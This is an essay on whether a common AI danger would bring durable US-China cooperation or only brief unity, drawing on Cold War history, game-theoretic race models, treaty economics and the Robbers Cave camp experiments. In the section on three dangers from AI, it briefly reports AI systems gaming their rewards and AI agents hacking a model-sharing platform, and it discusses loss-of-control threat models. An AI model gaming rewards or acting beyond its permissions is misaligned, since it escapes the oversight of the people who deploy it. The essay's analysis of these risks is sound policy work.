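# Would a Shared AI Threat Produce Durable International Cooperation or Brief Unity?

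## The claim and how it can be tested

Many people believe that rival states would set aside their quarrels if one danger threatened them all. In recent years, commentators have argued that the United States and China would work together to contain advanced AI if it put both countries at risk. The idea is older than AI, and in its best-known version the shared threat is an alien invasion.

At the Geneva summit in November 1985, US president Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a walk with only their interpreters. Gorbachev recalled in a 2009 interview, recounted in Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*, that Reagan suddenly asked whether the Soviets would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev answered, "No doubt about it," and Reagan said, "We too." The wording rests on Gorbachev's memory after 24 years,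 but other records confirm that Reagan had the idea in mind that week. The U.S. State Department's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985), a memorandum kept secret until 2000, records him telling the Soviet foreign minister over dinner that news of hostile aliens approaching on Halley's Comet would unite all the peoples of the world. Two weeks after the summit, in *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985), Reagan told pupils in Maryland that he had remarked to Gorbachev how easy their task would be under such a threat.

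In Gorbachev's version, the aliens attack the United States, and the Soviet Union comes to its aid, as an ally would. In Reagan's, they endanger the whole planet, so each side fights for its own survival. Only Reagan's version describes a common threat, meaning a danger that two or more rivals each believe would harm them. Invading aliens would also be a common enemy because they are hostile. A disease or a runaway technology can be a common threat without being an enemy.

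Reagan took the theme to the United Nations on 21 September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). He said he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if an alien threat appeared, then asked whether an alien force was not already present in the form of war and the threat of war. Gorbachev (1987) had made much the same point seven months earlier in *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*. He said he would not dispute Reagan's hypothesis, but that the troubles already inside "our common home" mattered more, above all nuclear weapons.

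So both leaders accepted that they already faced a common threat, but their differences remained. In that same UN speech, Reagan pressed Moscow to leave Afghanistan and complained about Soviet conduct over the Persian Gulf. He also saw his Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against missiles, as a possible way to end the nuclear danger, while Gorbachev expected it to start an arms race in space. Yet Reagan also told the UN that the two governments had agreed in principle to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons. The episode counts against the idea that a shared danger ends a rivalry, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that rivals may still cooperate on the danger itself.

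### The AI version and the states it concerns

Most writers on AI now defend something closer to the modest claim. Friedman's New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, predicts that AI will leave the two countries with "no choice" but to compete fiercely and cooperate deeply at the same time. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) contrasts the danger of human extinction with President Trump's talk of a race that one country must win. GZERO Media's (2025) summary of an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called preventing an AI takeover one of the few issues on which governments might align, because it is in everyone's interest.

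A 2020 survey counted 72 research projects in 37 countries on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that count but treats the United States and China as the two states at the forefront. Both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for either to stop the other by force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race with just two players because it argues that few places have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

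Other countries still affect what the United States and China can do. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between them. In the LessWrong post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a writer named Brit asks whether the great powers might unite at the expense of such places. That is a fair worry about any bargain between rivals, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could create new opponents elsewhere.

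### Three dangers from AI

"The AI threat" covers at least three dangers, and a government may fear one while ignoring the others.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Roussel and colleagues call it a public cost, because a system that escapes its makers endangers their rivals too. It is the closest AI equivalent to Reagan's aliens. Rendall and colleagues explain that it could happen because developers train systems by rewarding results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. They cite the August 2026 investigations of OpenAI's agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The researcher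 Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

In an interview with Fortune, Hinton distinguished misuse by small groups from loss of control. He said people with bad intentions already use AI for fake videos and cyberattacks, and may soon use it to make viruses. A terrorist cell with an engineered virus would threaten both Americans and Chinese. But misuse is a less dependable common threat than loss of control, because many attackers choose their victims. If a criminal gang robs only one country's banks, the other government has little reason to help catch it.

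The remaining danger is that a rival gains the upper hand. This cannot be a common threat, because each side wants the outcome the other fears. It also drives the AI race. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in 2026. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing toward superintelligence, and note that Washington itself has loosened its chip export controls several times. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

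Fear of a rival also increases the danger of losing control of AI, because it drives a race that leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and tempts developers to cut corners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, however, argued in 2024 that the danger of AI is a reason for the United States to race, because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and use the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. Two people can therefore be equally convinced that AI could escape human control and still recommend opposite policies.

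*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses an invented example to show how a government could accept that AI threatens all humanity and build it anyway. In the example, American officials see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not, an outcome they consider equally disastrous. Officials who care only about national survival will then go ahead, even though both countries share the danger.

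### Two games, and what verification does

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. In both, each of two states can race, pushing ahead as fast as possible, or show restraint, accepting limits if the other does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gains the lead if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races. Both sides therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Promises alone do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

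In a coordination game, which writers on AI often call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if, and only if, it expects the other to. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because neither side gains by being the only one to change course. Which of them results depends on what each side expects of the other.

Katzke and Futerman believe that the contest over superintelligence is a coordination game. They argue that winning it would bring a risk of war, of losing control and of a dangerous concentration of power at home, so a government confident that its rival had stopped would prefer to stop too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the contest may or may not be a coordination game, depending largely on how bad losing control looks compared with the prize for winning.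 They stress that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be larger or smaller than the real one.

Reagan's intuition, stated more exactly, is that a common threat promotes cooperation if it makes even winning alone look bad, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If this is the mechanism, cooperation should weaken as fear fades, because officials who stop believing in the danger will again be tempted to break away. Fear alone may never be enough, because two frightened governments that distrust each other can still both race.

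Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, addresses distrust without changing either side's preferences. A government has less reason to race if it can see its rival holding back, and it cannot expect to cheat unnoticed if it knows its rival is watching. Katzke and Futerman point out that the checks need not be perfect. The worse the race looks compared with joint restraint, the less certainty each side requires.

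However, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the other side's security. Katzke and Futerman draw on their work, which examines why arms control is rare. In his 1987 speech, Gorbachev asked for the strictest verification and, in the same passage, for access to American bases in other countries, whose governments would also have had to consent. Verification could be easier or harder for AI. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. But Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

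### Durable cooperation and brief unity

Rivals can respond to a common threat and then drift apart again, so it is not enough to ask whether they ever cooperated. Durable cooperation is cooperation that still changes what rivals do after the alarm has faded or a new quarrel has begun. Brief unity is a rise in goodwill or joint action that ends when the alarm does. Four questions help to tell them apart in any particular case:

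- How long did the cooperation last? A date for the treaty or the handshake is only a start; what matters is when the parties stopped behaving differently because of it.
- Did it outlive the fear? Forty years of cooperation under an unchanging danger may reveal nothing about what happens when the danger recedes.
- Did it outlive a new quarrel? Rivals who cooperate in calm years may stop at the first crisis over something else. For the United States and China, Taiwan is the obvious candidate.
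- What held it together? Fear, habit, money, inspectors and a powerful outsider are all possible answers, and some of them are much easier to reproduce for AI than others.

The Geneva summit is mixed evidence. According to the National Security Archive (2005), it produced a joint statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev also pledged to prevent an arms race in space, but by February 1987 Gorbachev was accusing Reagan's administration of scorning that pledge. The negotiations survived the quarrel, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle later that year. The nuclear danger persisted throughout, however, so these two years cannot show whether cooperation would outlast the fear.

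The last of the four questions may matter most for policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, ran simulations of an AI race and concluded that the best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and then signing agreements with rigorous verification. If they are right, a sudden scare would come too late for most of these steps. Simulations cannot settle the matter, because the players know that nothing real is at stake.

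### Evidence about people and evidence about states

The same caution applies to much of the best-controlled evidence, which concerns boys at summer camps, students in laboratories and voters answering pollsters. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Felicitas Flade, a social psychologist at Mainz, describes experiments in which participants watched speakers from two groups, such as Black and White people or Jews and Arabs, discuss either everyday life or a common threat like terrorism or disease. Participants then had to remember who had said what. When the topic was a common threat, they were less likely to confuse a speaker with another member of the same group, which suggests that they were paying less attention to group membership. Flade found the effect even among Israeli Jewish and Arab participants. The experiments show an effect on perception, but they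 do not establish that a common threat would lead anyone to give up something valuable, let alone a weapon.

States also differ from individuals. Their leaders answer to generals, companies and legislatures, and may warm to a foreign counterpart while their officials go on planning for war. Reagan told the pupils in Maryland that "people don't start wars, governments do", and added that the hopes of the Soviet people had little or no direct effect on Soviet policy. In a laboratory, the experimenter enforces the rules and nobody has to worry about being invaded. But states have some advantages over students in an afternoon's game, because they can write treaties, send inspectors and keep records for decades. Experiments give researchers more control than historians have. A researcher can introduce a threat, remove it and compare the results with a group that never faced one, while a historian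 has only one Cold War to study and must guess how it would have gone without the bomb. Experiments are therefore most useful for learning whether a mechanism exists and how quickly it fades, and the record of actual governments is needed to learn whether it operates between states.

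## What theory says about cooperation under a common threat

The idea that an outside danger brings people together began as an observation about war. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) quotes the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what makes peace inside". The German sociologist Georg Simmel held a similar view, and in 1956 Lewis Coser built on Simmel's work to develop the general hypothesis that conflict with outsiders makes a group more cohesive. Coser thought this was true only if the members already cared about the group, because a group with little solidarity may fall apart under attack. He also suspected that leaders would look for enemies to unite their followers.

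All of this concerns peace within one group. The same mechanism can work against friendship between two groups that already dislike each other. For example, a fear of foreign AI that unites Americans may well make them more hostile to China.

Political scientists applied a related idea to states. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states join forces against whichever power is strongest. Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states ally against whoever seems most threatening. He thought this depended on a state's overall strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. His balance-of-threat theory explains why most rich countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, although it was the stronger superpower. They were more afraid of the Soviet Union.

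The wartime partnership between Washington and Moscow, which broke down after Hitler's defeat, fits this theory. By the factors on Walt's list, the United States and China also have good reasons to fear each other, since both are powerful, both have long-range weapons, and each suspects the other's aims. The theory implies that they would join forces against runaway AI only if each feared the AI more than it feared the other.

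### How a threat could change behaviour

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) surveys work by economists and biologists on why a common threat should help cooperation. It defines "enemy" broadly, including natural threats such as floods as well as armies. In some of the models, a threat makes each party's own effort more critical, so each loses more by slacking. Others treat the enemy as an opponent in a contest, against whom the remaining players form a coalition, or formalise the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Separate experiments test whether the presence of another group changes people's behaviour beyond what the payoffs would explain.

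How long cooperation lasts should depend on which of these mechanisms produced it. If a threat changes only the incentives to cooperate, cooperation should end when those incentives change back. If it changes how people feel about each other, those feelings might outlast the threat, or they might fade while the threat remains.

*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) gives the clearest model of critical effort. In a version with invented numbers, two neighbours share something worth 3 to each of them, and it costs each neighbour 2 to defend its own side. A storm strikes one side at random, and if that side has no defences, both neighbours lose everything. If both defend, each ends up with 1. But a neighbour who stops defending while the other continues saves the 2 and still has an even chance of keeping the 3, which is worth 1.5 on average. Not defending is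 also better if the other neighbour has given up. So neither defends and both lose everything, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

If the threat is an enemy who looks for the undefended side instead of a storm, a neighbour who stops defending while the other defends is certain to lose everything. Each neighbour's best response to the other's defence is then to defend too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game and leaves both better off than they would be facing a storm. De Jaegher and Hoyer point out that the enemy would therefore do well to attack at random. They also argue that a well-meaning government may prefer to leave its people unsure whether a danger is natural or hostile.

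By the same arithmetic, however, a neighbour who defends alone loses 0.5 on average against the storm but 2 against the enemy. An intelligent enemy makes joint defence possible but also makes defending alone a worse choice, so neighbours who distrust each other may still leave both sides undefended.

How De Jaegher and Hoyer's model applies to AI depends on which kind of danger officials have in mind. A laboratory accident in one country that harms the whole world resembles an accident at a nuclear plant, which they count as a natural threat. An AI system that searched for the country with the weakest defences would be closer to what they call an enemy. The evidence for the distinction is mixed. Weisel and Zultan cite a 2020 experiment by Pat Barclay and Stephen Benard, in which people cooperated more when the experimenters presented a threat as coming from other people. But they also cite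 field studies that found more trust and willingness to help after natural disasters, which the model would not predict.

### When a threat makes people look after themselves

Weisel and Zultan argue that an outside threat can reduce cooperation as well as increase it. People who think their group is in danger help the group, while people who think they are personally in danger help themselves. The same event can provoke either reaction, depending on how people see it.

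One experiment compared a threat to the group with a threat to individuals, using a game between two teams of three. Each player could keep some money or contribute it. Contributing helped the player's own team and hurt the other. The payoffs were the same in both versions of the game, and only the instructions differed. One version described the payoffs as the result of comparing the two teams' totals, which made the other team look like a danger to the whole group. The other version told players how much each contribution by an opponent would cost them personally.

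Under the group wording, adding a rival team raised contributions only slightly overall, though among people with cooperative dispositions they rose from 33 to 55 percent. Under the individual wording, contributions fell from 61 to 31 percent. The wording evidently mattered even without a rival team, since the starting levels differed so much. In a later experiment the gap was smaller, with players contributing 48 percent of their tokens under a group threat and 38 percent under an individual one.

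Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the argument but cannot rule out other explanations. One study found that after a cyclone, people who had met its victims became more generous, while people whose own property was damaged became less generous. Another found that companies gave more to charity after small local disasters and less after major ones. If that pattern is general, a worse scare will not always bring more cooperation.

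Weisel and Zultan studied cooperation among members of one team, so their work applies to rival governments only by analogy. For the United States and China, the endangered group would have to be humanity, or at least the two countries together. A government that sees AI mainly as a danger to its own country is like the player who reads the individual instructions, and it may respond by hoarding chips and talent.

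### A worked example

An example with invented payoffs shows what a common threat can and cannot do. Two states each choose between racing and restraint. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Racing by either state or both also creates a chance of a disaster that would hurt them equally. Each state then bears an expected loss E, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its cost.

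| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0 − E, B: 5 − E |
| **A races** | A: 5 − E, B: 0 − E | A: 1 − E, B: 1 − E |

If there is no danger, E is zero and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the danger is real and the rival holds back, racing yields 5 − E and restraint yields 3, so restraint is better only if E is greater than 2. If the rival races instead, holding back yields 0 − E and racing yields 1 − E, so racing is better by 1 however large E is. Once E passes 2, the game therefore becomes a coordination game, in which the two states still need to trust each other.

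A higher E reduces the trust each side needs. When E is 3, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. When E is 11, anything over 10 percent is enough.

Suppose the disaster would lower each state's payoff by 30, and officials put the chance of it at 10 percent. E is then 3, and a pact can hold. After a few quiet years, officials lower their estimate to 5 percent. E falls to 1.5, so a state now expects 3.5 from breaking the pact and 3 from keeping it. The pact fails only because the estimate changed, even though the disaster would be just as bad as before and neither state had cheated.

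Inspection can save the pact even if the fear does not return. Suppose inspectors would catch a secret project early enough to cut the lone racer's prize from 5 to 4. Each state then does better to restrain itself when the other does, as long as E is greater than 1. The pact therefore survives when E is 1.5, though each state must still be more than two-thirds sure that the other will restrain itself.

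*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model to compare possible AI agreements. In that model, an agreement is more stable if the first state to break it gains little chance of winning the race, and if keeping the agreement greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that both states face the whole of E as soon as either one races. A 1992 model of cooperation among animals, by Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin, rests on a different assumption. In that model, a harsher environment first makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and then, if conditions worsen further, to cooperate even if the partner doesn't. The two states in the example never reach that second stage. Real states could reach it only if one country's restraint made the world safer while its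 rival kept racing, and models of an AI race disagree about whether it would.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world government exists to force states to join a treaty or stay in it. Economists who study environmental agreements therefore look for treaties that self-interested states would keep. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the usual test. A treaty has internal stability if no member would gain by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would gain by joining.

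In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) argues that a self-enforcing treaty must give members no reason to rewrite their obligations and outsiders no reason to change their behaviour. He illustrates this with the rules of a laboratory game. Six countries have €40 each and must pay €120 between them to prevent a disaster. If they fall short, there is a 90 percent chance that each of them loses everything it has left. Under a treaty that all six join, each pays €20 and keeps €20.

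One country might leave, hoping the others will cover its share. But the remaining five can respond by paying only €84 in total. The country that left must then pay the missing €36 itself, which leaves it with €4. Refusing would be no better, because a 10 percent chance of keeping €40 is also worth €4 on average. The five members keep €23.20 each, so leaving was a mistake. In such cases, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

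This works only if everyone knows the threshold beyond which the disaster occurs, and if avoiding the disaster is worth far more than it costs. When the net benefit is smaller, treaties in Barrett's model usually achieve only modest cuts in emissions. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination normally collapses, because a country that contributes slightly less makes the disaster only slightly more likely. That country keeps all the savings but shares the extra risk with everyone else, so every country is tempted to contribute too little. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less. Barrett concludes that fear of a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold makes cooperation more urgent but no easier to achieve.

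AI looks more like his discouraging case, because nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of it. Negotiators could set a limit themselves, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, but a state that exceeded it would not set off the disaster by doing so.

The comparison with climate is too pessimistic in one respect, because each of two rival great powers would bear about half of any extra danger it created, whereas a typical country bears a tiny fraction of the harm from its own emissions. But the comparison is too optimistic about compliance. Barrett assumes that countries are free to stay out of a treaty but will keep their promises if they join, since international custom holds that treaties are binding. The main fear about an AI agreement is that a government will sign it and then secretly build a forbidden system.

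### Four situations in an AI race

Roussel and colleagues built their May 2026 model to test the common view that a state always does better to race towards superintelligence. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner's advantage harms it. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a harm of size C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure the researchers chose in light of surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses and wins always keeps control.

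The best choices depend on C and on the capability gap between the two states. The researchers describe four situations:

- In Safe Harmony, losing control looks so bad that both states pause.
- In Trust, the states face a coordination game.
- In Preemption, both states race because each fears being overtaken more than it fears a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

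The paper's formulas show how large C must be for two evenly matched states. If C is 2, losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

| Conditions when the states are level | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
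| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the model, unlike in the worked example, a large enough danger makes pausing worthwhile even when the rival races, because a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, it wins safely. Under the conditions in the table's top row, a state that pauses keeps an 18 percent chance of winning and lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. C has to be so high because pausing is a large sacrifice for a small reduction in risk.

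When one state has a clear lead, the state behind is more likely to keep racing. Suppose the prize is winner-takes-all, there is little uncertainty, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the state behind should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, fear restrains only the leader.

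The model assumes that both states agree on the size of C and that each acts as a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and mention that an American president also has elections to win. A more serious objection is that when both states pause in the model, one of them still goes on to win the full prize, only more safely. A lasting ban on superintelligence would mean giving the prize up, and a government that wanted it would have to be much more afraid before it agreed to a ban.

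The single choice is also a problem, because governments must keep choosing to maintain a moratorium. The researchers expect that in a longer game, pausing would stop being rational once further safety work was worth less than a head start. So the model helps explain why rivals might begin a pause, but it is of little use for predicting how long they would keep to it.

### Rewriting the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper then revises step by step.

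The first change to the game cuts the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. A race would increase several separate risks, including nuclear instability and preventive war, and give societies less time to adapt. It would also make much safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if the developer can stop. However, this change does not weaken the temptation to race alone, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

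They then reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, on the grounds that building AGI first might not bring domination. A rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres, and a small lead might not be decisive anyway. Finally, they turn the game into a coordination game by raising the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the risk of war.

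The authors ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. They assume that a rival's decision to race is never certain, and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it knew its rival would race regardless. Even in their final table, racing is the better response to a rival that races, with a payoff of 1 compared with 0 for holding back.

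The strongest objection is to the last step. Cooperation gets its extra value from benefits such as shared safety work and reliable checks, which the two states would have only after they had learned to cooperate. Without those benefits, mutual restraint is worth only as much to each state as racing while the other holds back. Officials who expect superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy will not accept that the prize for racing alone is lower, so for them the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

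### When a race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more fundamental objection to the hope that fear will restrain rivals. Tan models a race in which two players decide when to deploy AGI, and each expects the other to press ahead. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whichever one deployed, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, just as E does in the worked example when the rival races. Tan finds that making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

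A shared catastrophe that changed nobody's behaviour would be strong evidence against Reagan's intuition. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. The proposed remedies change the payoffs by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or by sharing the prize with the loser.

Tan compares this result with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The RAND model covers the period before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate. If both models are right, a common threat does most to encourage cooperation early, and governments that wait for a disaster to prompt them may act too late.

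But the cost cancels only if a player cannot make the world safer by holding back, and if its rival will race regardless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, two AI firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but the risk rises the further it goes beyond that. A leader that slows down reduces the danger to both firms, and its rival may slow down in response.

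When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or slow down. In one numerical example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it also races and 0.3396 if it slows down. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing.

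Restraint in this model can also last without a continuing emergency, as long as the firms still believe in the risk. Firms that keep pace with safety research face no danger, but they hold back because they know what would happen if they went further. The threat of a renewed race can support restraint too. The two firms can agree to keep pace with safety research and to race forever if either breaks away, provided that both prefer keeping pace together to racing together.

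Secrecy weakens this arrangement. AI companies can see what their rivals release, but not what they are testing internally. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint fails if this delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies that care only about profit, but suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. Their most debatable assumption is that both firms always know where the safety line is. Barrett's work on uncertain thresholds suggests that cooperation would be much harder if they did not.

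An agreement could also end while both governments are still afraid. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to react. In one example, the pause can last 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Different starting figures would give different durations, but any pause that lets the stock of chips keep growing will become harder to police.

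## Summer-camp experiments on shared goals

Cooperation may outlast a threat if cooperating has changed how the two sides feel about each other. Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born social psychologist who had seen war in his youth, wanted to know what could change the feelings of hostile groups. Between 1949 and 1954, he and his colleagues ran three summer camps in the United States, where they turned groups of boys into rivals and planned to reconcile them. Bazar describes the camps in *Journey to Robbers Cave* as Sherif's small-scale model of relations between nations.

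The boys reconciled only at the last camp, held in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) describe it almost hour by hour in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, so readers can see when the boys' goodwill appeared and when it gave out.

### Making two groups into enemies

The researchers chose healthy, sociable boys of about eleven from settled, middle-class Protestant families in one city, so that differences in background could not explain any hostility that developed. None had failed at school, and none knew any of the others. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave*, the 22 boys slept in two cabins out of sight and hearing of each other. Each group spent the first days swimming, hiking and cooking on its own. One named itself the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. The researchers posed as camp staff and wrote up their notes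 in private.

The two groups then competed in a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other contests, with a trophy for the winning group and a knife and medal for each of its members. The boys began insulting each other at the first game. After losing a tug-of-war that evening, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin at night, and the Eagles raided theirs in daylight, armed with sticks and bats. By the end, both groups even objected to eating in the same hall at the same time.

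The staff kept the groups mostly apart for a day, then brought them together seven times over the next two days with no task that required cooperation. The boys took part in two tests in the same room, watched two short films, shared three meals and set off firecrackers on the Fourth of July. Each group nearly always kept to its own side. When one Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand, he dropped his, and most of the other Rattlers did the same. The seventh meeting, a lunch, turned into a fight with rolls and mashed potatoes that lasted eight to ten minutes. As the Eagles left, the two groups promised to resume it at supper.

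Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact alone had merely given the boys more occasions for abuse. That fairly describes the two days of meetings, but the meetings began only two days after the tournament ended, so the experiment cannot show what a month of shared meals would have done.

### Water, a film and a truck

Sherif's alternative was a superordinate goal, his term for a goal that both groups want badly and neither can reach alone. The first came on the afternoon of the lunchtime fight. The staff had secretly closed the valve on the camp's water tank and stuffed sacking into its tap. They told the boys that the water had failed and that finding the fault would take about 25 people. The boys searched in separate parties, each from one group, and met at the tank, most of them thirsty. They took turns pulling out the sacking, sharing knives and advice, until a Rattler suggested letting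 one of the Eagles' adults try. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had brought no canteens.

While the two groups worked to restore the camp's water supply, boys from both caught lizards and made whistles together. A few hours later, at supper, they threw leftovers, bottle caps and paper at each other, at first in good humour and then seriously. Working together had not prevented this, but the throwing stopped for good the next morning, when the cook warned the boys that she would not be able to cook such good meals if they kept making such a mess. Later that day, on hearing of a possible camping trip, the Rattlers' leader asked, "Are those damn Eagles going?"

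The second goal was to get a film, *Treasure Island*. The staff already had it at the camp, but they told the boys it would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. The boys voted for each group to contribute $3.50. Two homesick Eagles had gone home before the tournament, so the nine remaining Eagles owed 39 cents each and the eleven Rattlers owed 31. The boys accepted the difference because they were judging fairness between groups. They ate supper together without complaint, although two of them nearly came to blows. Most sat with their own group to watch the film.

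The staff had no shared problem ready for the following day, and the groups went back to their separate areas. Even so, they agreed, without being told to, to take turns entering the dining hall first. This small rule settled a daily source of insults. The boys now knew the camp well, and it was becoming hard for Sherif and colleagues to invent problems that would seem both important and real. The staff therefore took the boys to a lake 60 miles away.

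There, the driver pretended that the truck he needed to fetch lunch would not start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to the bumper and pulled. At the first attempt, the Eagles mostly took one end of the rope and the Rattlers the other, but at the second they mixed freely. When the truck "stalled" again before supper, they hardly needed to discuss it. The staff had also mixed up the parts of the two tents and bought the lunch meat in one eight-pound can. The Eagles' leader and other high-ranking members had just rejected a plan to share the cooking. But when the food arrived, boys from both groups began preparing it together while still arguing about the plan.

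That afternoon the boys faced a common threat that nobody had planned. The Rattlers saw a water moccasin, a venomous snake, and got out of the lake. When the Eagles arrived, the Rattlers warned them. All the boys talked about the snake on the pier for about 15 minutes, then swam together in another spot. They had already moved the truck and prepared a meal together, so the snake may have added little to their cooperation.

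The final goal was a trip to Arkansas, and the staff announced that only one truck was fit to make it. One Rattler wanted his group to go without the Eagles, but the Rattlers' leader argued for taking everyone, and all the boys piled in. On the road they laughed about the raids. Back at camp, the two groups lined up separately for supper and disagreed about whose turn it was to go in first, because the trip had upset their arrangement. A Rattler gave way, and they sat down at mixed tables. That night they entertained each other with songs and skits around a campfire, although the staff had given them no problem to solve.

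### How much changed

After the tournament and again on the last morning of camp, the researchers asked the boys to name their friends and the boys they disliked, and to rate each group on words they had used during the quarrel, such as "brave" and "sneaky".

| Share of each group's answers | After the tournament | Last morning |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% |
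| Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Rattlers' dislikes that were of Eagles | 75% | 15% |
| Eagles' dislikes that were of Rattlers | 95% | 47.1% |
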